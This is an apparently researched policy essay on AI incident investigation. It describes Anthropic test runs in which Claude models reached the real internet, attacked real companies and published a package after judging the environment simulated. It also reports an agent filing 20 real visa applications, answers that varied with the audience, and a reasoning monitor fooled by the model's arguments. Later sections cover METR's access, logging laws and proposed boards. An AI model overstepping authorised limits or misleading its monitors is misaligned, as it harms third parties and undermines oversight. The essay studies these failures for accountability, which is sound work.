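The search was possible only because Anthropic generally keeps transcripts of these tests. If it had deleted them after 30 days, its default for customers' conversations in 2025, the evidence from January and April would have been gone by July.

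### A badly configured test or a badly behaved model

In July Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by its models. There was strong evidence that the test was badly configured. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret. Anthropic and Irregular had not checked every route to the internet beforehand, and nobody was watching the runs live.

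Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but did not explain in its July report what each company had understood or who should have checked. Irregular, which could help answer these questions, was still conducting its own investigation at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Six weeks later Anthropic changed its view of the models and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed, because it had relied on Claude's chain of thought. Mythos 5 had at one point reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026.

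To test whether Mythos 5 had weighed the evidence fairly, Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript with the record changed, and showed pieces of the record to fresh copies of the model.

| What Anthropic did | Result |
|---|---|
| Showed fresh copies each tool result on its own | They judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems; in the original run the model clearly did so for about 1 per cent of its actions |
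| Added hints that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan | The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent either way |
| Stated plainly that the target was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
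| Reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch | It stopped in 90 per cent of runs if the reminder came immediately before, and in 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier |

The gap between 79 and 1 per cent probably overstates the model's bias. Anthropic's prompt had falsely told the original model that it had no internet access, which gave it a good reason to suspect a simulation. The fresh copies did not see that prompt. They also had to answer the question directly, whereas the original model could ignore it.

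The experiment with hints is better evidence of misbehaviour. A careful agent would stop when it saw a serious chance of harming a real company. With hints, Mythos 5 acknowledged that possibility more often but carried on just as often. It was reckless because it required near certainty before it would hold back, but it does not seem to have been set on attacking real systems, since a plain statement stopped it from using the original route.

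Anthropic also interrupted copies of the run to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers shortly after it chose its plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package. Its answers depended partly on the audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of cases when told that its reply was a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave weak evidence that the model was less sure than it claimed, but these tools can produce false explanations.

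The reminder results are relevant to both the test and the model. Anthropic had suggested in July that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But a reminder's effect faded within three turns, and the original run had almost 1,900 actions, so a single line at the start might not have worked for the whole run.

Anthropic also reran the other models. In July it had been somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest, stopped by itself. In most reruns that model kept attacking, so the good outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

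These experiments have weaknesses. Another copy of Claude invented some of the replies that the rerun models received from their tools, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, which is reasonable. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that run. In July it had withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations attacked.

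By ICAO's definition, the configuration and the models' behaviour are both among the causes. Isolating the tests properly would have prevented all four incidents, and a more cautious model would have stopped even with an open connection.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training. It found biased reasoning in training transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet.

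The reasoning in a transcript can mislead an AI that investigators use to read it. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated. The Claude model that reviewed 9.2 million transcripts might have made the same mistake in cases that nobody has found yet.

### What METR may see and publish

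By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. In July Anthropic was also discussing whether METR could run the models involved. OpenAI's terms were much narrower, with six days on site, fixed dates and no access to the main model.

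METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. If the eight weeks began on 9 September, they ended on 4 November unless METR and Anthropic extended them. In early December, METR's home page featured its OpenAI investigation but no report on Anthropic's incidents. Until METR publishes its findings, the public account of why the models acted as they did comes from Anthropic, which built them.

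METR's access to Anthropic has widened beyond this inquiry. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

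The earlier terms gave Anthropic more control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

Anthropic has redacted far more under the newer terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a separate study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence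 METR found most informative, because it could help other developers.

That is partly because investigators with deeper access see more secrets that a company will want to remove. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted material. If the incident inquiry follows the same terms, METR will be able to publish an unfavourable conclusion but perhaps not the evidence for it. Incident transcripts should contain fewer commercial secrets than research data, but an explanation based on the model's training would run into the same problem.

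### Whether an invited investigator can be independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably bar METR from this work.

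Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the November study, though it used free computing credits. Its *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments raised in the six months to August. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

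Money therefore seems a smaller problem than friendship, which remains a problem even when disclosed. Six people are also too few to read more than a tiny fraction of 481 million transcripts, so they will depend on AI tools and Anthropic's help to find the important ones.

Gyges's objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. Anthropic does seem to accept that governments have a role. It has set a target of 15 December for a proposal on how they could support embedded evaluators, including the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

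On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November study. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Aviation rules are similar in that foreign representatives may see evidence but not disclose it. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

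## Laws and proposals for investigators and evidence

METR's investigators entered OpenAI and Anthropic by invitation, and either company could have refused, whereas aviation investigators have a right to the evidence. Legislators and officials in Britain, the European Union and the United States have begun to write rules for AI failures, but most of them leave the investigation to the company involved.

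| Rule | Who investigates | Records to keep | Who can demand evidence | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No-blame inspectors, besides the regulator and the police | Data that the vehicle's authorisation requires | All three | A yearly report on how the vehicles perform |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, under a national authority | Automatic logs, for at least six months | The national authority | Usually nothing about a single incident |
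| EU Product Liability Directive | The injured person's lawyers and experts | None under the directive itself | A court | Whatever comes out in the case |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it chooses | None specified for incidents | Nobody gets a right to the logs | A yearly anonymised summary |
| US federal practices of October 2026 | The developer, voluntarily | Evidence and tamper-resistant logs, voluntarily | Nobody | Nothing required |

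### Inspectors for self-driving vehicles in Britain

Britain has come closest to copying aviation, though only for vehicles. The 2024 Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to understand and reduce the risks of self-driving vehicles. They can enter premises, collect evidence and question people, but they may not establish blame or liability. The Act also makes it an offence, in some circumstances, for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false safety information. An omission like Cruise's could be prosecuted under such a rule.

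The idea of a no-blame investigator came from the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, Arnold and Perren (2022) worked out for the transport department how the investigator's work would fit with other inquiries. The police would look for crimes by human drivers. A regulator would check whether the vehicle met the safety claims behind its approval, and could impose sanctions. The no-blame investigator, an independent authority, would look for causes and share the lessons.

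They expected the manufacturer, with the operator's help, to do most of the regulator's work of finding causes. The independent authority would then be the only outsider to establish causes first-hand, which is a strong argument for having one. Arnold and Perren wanted the authority to examine collisions directly at first, and to study patterns across many events as the data grew. Their scheme also covers near misses and driving that would earn a human a penalty even if nobody is hurt. It would cover a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus, which the American crash-reporting order missed in Waymo's case.

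The government has been slow to set up a Road Safety Investigation Branch. It announced the branch in June 2022 and was still promising to set it up in its road safety strategy of January 2026. In 2025 it aimed to bring the whole Automated Vehicles Act into force in the second half of 2027. Arnold and Perren thought the branch could take on the independent role, but the government had planned it mainly as a body that analyses statistics and seldom visits a crash. If the branch is to investigate robotaxis, it will need people who can secure the data in a car's memory within days and interpret it.

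### Logs and reports under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the main job to the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its name. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. These work in stages:

1. Under Article 12, the system must record events automatically.
2. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.
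3. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. It has ten days if someone died and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.
4. The provider must then investigate without delay. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes until it has told the authorities.

The last rule protects evidence that a company might otherwise destroy by fixing a fault quickly, much as American law protects wreckage until the NTSB takes custody. The authority can also demand documents and, under stricter conditions, source code. But the authority starts from the provider's own inquiry and is not required to publish a finding on cause.

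The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs is also too short for some failures. Anthropic took at least that long to find its January 2026 break-in, so a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence by then.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars have their own safety rules and fall largely outside the Act.

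Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. An accompanying voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and asks for a root cause analysis.

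OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to LawAI's essay *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Act may not have required it to. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and most of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so another company could have argued that it had nothing to report.

### Evidence for injured people

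The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers victims' claims over products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A claimant still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in three ways.

- If the claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require it in a form that people can readily understand.
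- If the maker fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The maker can rebut each presumption. In Key Largo, Judge Bloom refused to treat the alleged defect as proved because she had too little evidence that Tesla had hidden the snapshot on purpose. Under the directive, failing to disclose the snapshot after a court order would have shifted the burden to Tesla without the victims having to prove a motive.

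A maker that never recorded anything has nothing to disclose, so the rule could reward poor record-keeping. The directive's preamble partly addresses this problem by also allowing a court to presume a defect when a product can't log its operation as the law requires. The AI Act's logging duty will therefore also matter in damages claims.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost private data. PocketOS, a company that lost business records, could not use it. A successful claim also does not oblige anyone to explain the failure to the public.

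### American reporting rules

American state laws have a similar gap. California, New York and Illinois all require developers of frontier models (the most powerful ones) to report certain incidents. LaRoche points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) that none of the three laws specifies what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. California exempts the reports from its public-records law.

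The definitions in California's law are narrow. The law covers catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025) summarises as injury to at least 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it as a loss of control. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

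These deadlines also run from discovery, so they never begin for a company that doesn't look for incidents. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and that the prime minister said OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, through a general email inbox. A 15-day limit would have shortened only the time between discovery and notification. To make discovery faster, a law would have to require companies to monitor their tests or search their records at set intervals.

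The federal government has begun to define incidents more broadly. In October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for developers who train and test advanced AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes their central term, the "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and so compromises the limits or oversight its operator had set. The term covers even incidents that harm nobody outside the company, but not those caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions.

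The term covers, for example, a case that Anthropic disclosed the same month. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. No attacker was involved, and the department said its systems were never compromised, so a rule about hacking would not have applied.

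Under the practices, companies should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse root causes and strengthen controls before they restart a system. These steps address LaRoche's complaint quite well. If OpenAI had followed them in early July, it would have saved the agents' message board before rebuilding the service that held it. But the practices set no penalty for companies that ignore them, and companies still investigate themselves.

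The AI Incident Reporting Act, a Republican House bill from June 2026, would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. The department would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). According to a release reproduced by Capitol Releases, developers could file a first report and add to it later. This would suit AI incidents because the first explanation is often wrong, as OpenAI's account of its agents' motive was.

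### The review board that lost its members

Until recently, the United States had something like an accident board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021. The board completed three reviews. In the last one, from April 2024, it blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft for letting a group linked to China read senior officials' email.

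*Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the new administration dismissed the cyber board's members in January 2025, halfway through a review of Chinese hacking of American telephone networks, and had not announced any replacements by November 2026. It also describes a run of outages that month at Microsoft, air traffic control and the NSA, with each organisation left to explain its own.

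The Cyber Safety Review Board was already weak. It could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, so it depended on companies' goodwill. It also could not choose its own cases, which had to come from the head of CISA, the homeland security secretary or the president. Its members had other jobs, some of them at technology companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Senate testimony from 2024, compares this arrangement to an air crash investigation run by the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and executives of BlackRock and Delta.

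The Biden administration proposed establishing the Cyber Safety Review Board in law and giving it subpoena power in DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which Congress did not pass. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board's Efficacy* (2025), Representative Andrew Garbarino opposed giving the board subpoena power while its conflicts of interest remained. He thought companies would hesitate to share information with a board that included their competitors, and said its process for choosing cases "appears non-existent".

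He was right about the conflicts of interest, but they are a reason to change who sits on a board. A board without subpoena power depends more on companies because it has to keep them willing to talk.

Two bills of 2026 would create a successor.

| | Markey's bill (September) | ROOT CAUSE Act (17 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | A Democratic senator | A Republican and a Democrat in the House |
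| Body | Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations | National Cyber and AI Investigations Board |
| Position | Independent, coordinating with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA |
| Task | Review agent-led hacks, near misses and gaps in regulation, without assigning fault | Determine root causes and recommend how to prevent similar incidents |

The president would choose the five people on Markey's board, subject to the Senate's approval, and each would serve for five years. At most three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ its own engineers and forensic experts. According to Johnson, it would mainly investigate hacks that affect federal computers or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is probably neither, so the board might have had to treat the break-in there, the best-known AI break-in of the year, as a near miss or a weakness in the AI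 supply chain. The visa applications would fit more easily because they reached a federal website, but only if the board considered them a hack.

A board inside CISA might have to judge whether its own parent agency had given bad advice, because CISA helped to write the October practices. South Korea's air accident board, which sat under the transport ministry, lost families' trust for a similar reason. Herr (2024) told the Senate that only a body insulated from markets and "government turnover" could take a long-term view. His claim is supported by what happened a year later, when a new administration took office and CISA's parent department dismissed the previous board.

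Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027. Supporters hope for more from the next Congress, but Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that the parties are split. House Democrats want new rules after the AI break-ins, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws.

### Whether the aviation model would work for AI

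The break-ins of 2026 are a good case for sharing lessons through a common investigator. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI announced an incident in July, but OpenAI's staff had seen in late May that an agent had accessed the internet without authorisation. If an investigator had passed on that warning, Anthropic might have searched in June.

A permanent body would also build skill. METR and Redwood Research had to work out how to test whether OpenAI's transcripts were complete and how to date events inside them. Another team could reuse those methods, but only if someone employs that team. People also have more reason to believe an official investigator than the company when the evidence favours the company, as it did in the Texas Tesla crash.

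An AI accident board would investigate only some failures, which answers the objection that AI systems fail too often. A single popular chatbot may make more mistakes in an hour than the NTSB handles aviation events in a year. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal hub that would collect reports of AI incidents from every sector. Investigators could use these reports to spot patterns and choose a few cases for full inquiries, preferably by published criteria, which the old cyber board lacked.

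Investigations would still need scarce and expensive people. METR's inquiry at OpenAI took three investigators about four weeks from agreement to publication, or about 12 person-weeks. Thirty investigators working 45 weeks a year could complete about 110 inquiries of that size. Inquiries that also covered training and management might take ten times as long, so the same staff could complete about 11 a year, which would probably be enough for the most serious cases. Each inquiry would also need a large computing budget, as METR's did.

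Another objection is that laws and investigations are too slow. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, argues that AI laws go out of date almost as soon as legislators pass them. Before the cyber board existed, policy director Tatyana Bolton said in the R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?* that "the timelines alone" would make such a body almost impossible. A report that takes a year is still useful for an airliner that flies for decades, but an AI company may have retired the model by then.

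This is a serious objection to slow reports but a weaker one to investigation itself. Aviation authorities act before the final report is finished. The FAA issued its directive on the 737 MAX nine days after the Lion Air crash. Many causes also remain after a model is replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran tests on machines that had internet access they weren't supposed to have, and a new model in the same test would have had the same access. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) anticipates more complex incidents and calls for a board that can develop along with them. A statute should therefore set the investigators' powers and leave technical details, such as log formats, to rules that an agency can revise.

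Secrecy is a harder problem. Aircraft makers compete too, but they can learn much about one another's products by examining them. An AI company's training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and an investigator often needs them to explain an agent's behaviour. An investigating body with a trade-secrets rule like the NTSB's could publish secrets essential to a finding after giving the company notice. It should employ its own staff, so that no rival's engineer sees the evidence. This would give it less expertise than the party system provides, though the maker could still supply people to answer questions.

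National security also complicates publication. Transcripts of a break-in can contain working attack methods, or show abilities that a government wants to hide from other states. Investigators could publish the cause and the recommendations but withhold the method. However, a government could also classify embarrassing parts to protect a favoured company or its own project. A legislative committee with security clearance could compare the published report with the full one and say publicly whether the omissions changed the findings.

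International cooperation is further behind. Annex 13 requires a state to notify the other states concerned in an air crash, but Australia had to rely on OpenAI instead. Without a comparable agreement for AI, an American board could investigate OpenAI thoroughly and still have no obligation to the Australian government.

On balance, the accident investigation model seems to transfer to severe AI incidents and near misses of the same kind, provided investigators have subpoena power, permanent staff and a basis in law. It transfers badly to the many small failures, which are better handled through reporting and statistics than through individual inquiries.

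### Candour and liability

Even a board that can issue subpoenas needs people to talk freely, and liability discourages them. Hoefer notes that a frank report may state what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. These details help prevent the next incident, but a claimant or prosecutor also needs them to show what the company knew and when.

If OpenAI had reported a near miss on 27 June, when its staff saw test agents using an internal service as a message board, other companies could have checked their own tests. An honest report would also have admitted that the test was still running. California is now suing OpenAI on the ground that the July attack was foreseeable, and it would probably quote that report in its case, so a cautious lawyer would have advised against writing it.

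The simplest remedy is to keep safety reports out of court, but victims have good reason to object. The crash victims in Key Largo spent years trying to get one file. If attaching a document to a safety report kept it out of court, a company would attach everything that looked bad.

Aviation law avoids most of this by protecting the investigators' report and leaving the underlying records open to the courts. A bereaved family can still obtain the airline's maintenance records and hire its own expert to interpret them. In the invented OpenAI case, the near-miss report would stay out of California's lawsuit, while the security alert and the staff's messages from 27 June would remain available. Claimants would have to work harder to reach the same conclusion, and this burden would fall on the people with the least money. It therefore makes sense to pair this protection with disclosure rules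 like Europe's.

Individuals, like companies, need protection from both prosecution and civil claims. An engineer who let a test continue may hesitate to answer investigators' questions, because Uber's safety operator in Tempe was prosecuted after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian.

Aviation gives stronger protection to people who report near misses. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the FAA since 1976, so that pilots can report mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who files a report within ten days of an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. This limit is sensible because a near miss leaves few victims whose claims the secrecy could damage.

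GovAI, an AI policy research group, has recommended extending AI reporting rules to near misses and encouraging early, candid reports, according to Hoefer. The October practices cover control near misses, which they define as events that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, and give companies a channel for sharing them with NIST, the NSA and CISA. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. NIST is a reasonable counterpart to NASA because it sets standards and doesn't punish anyone.

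Promises to protect people who report incidents have to be believable, though. According to Capitol Releases, the AI Incident Reporting Act would encourage good-faith reports and protect sensitive information, but it would also let officials share reports with intelligence agencies and the police where appropriate. That may be right for a serious attack, but it could also discourage a junior researcher from reporting a near miss.

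Anonymity is also much harder to provide. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same runway sign, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board would reveal its author's employer. An AI reporting scheme could publish combined findings from several companies, or wait until a few similar reports had come in. Both methods would delay warnings, so for an urgent danger it would be better to send the technical details to other developers privately and immediately. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, treats such continuous exchange as separate from a formal report to an authority, and the two probably need different legal protection.

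American law already protects some exchanges of this kind. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that share data about threats, and a House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would renew it. The Act was close to expiring in November 2026, when a White House task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026)). Lawmakers wrote the Act for attacks from outside, so they would need to clarify whether it also covers a company whose own agent was the intruder.

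Any of these protections should depend on honest conduct. A company that reports promptly and keeps its logs could have its report excluded from civil cases, even if its first explanation proves wrong. A company that deletes its logs or omits a fact its staff know, as Cruise did after its car dragged a pedestrian, should lose that protection and face a presumption against it.
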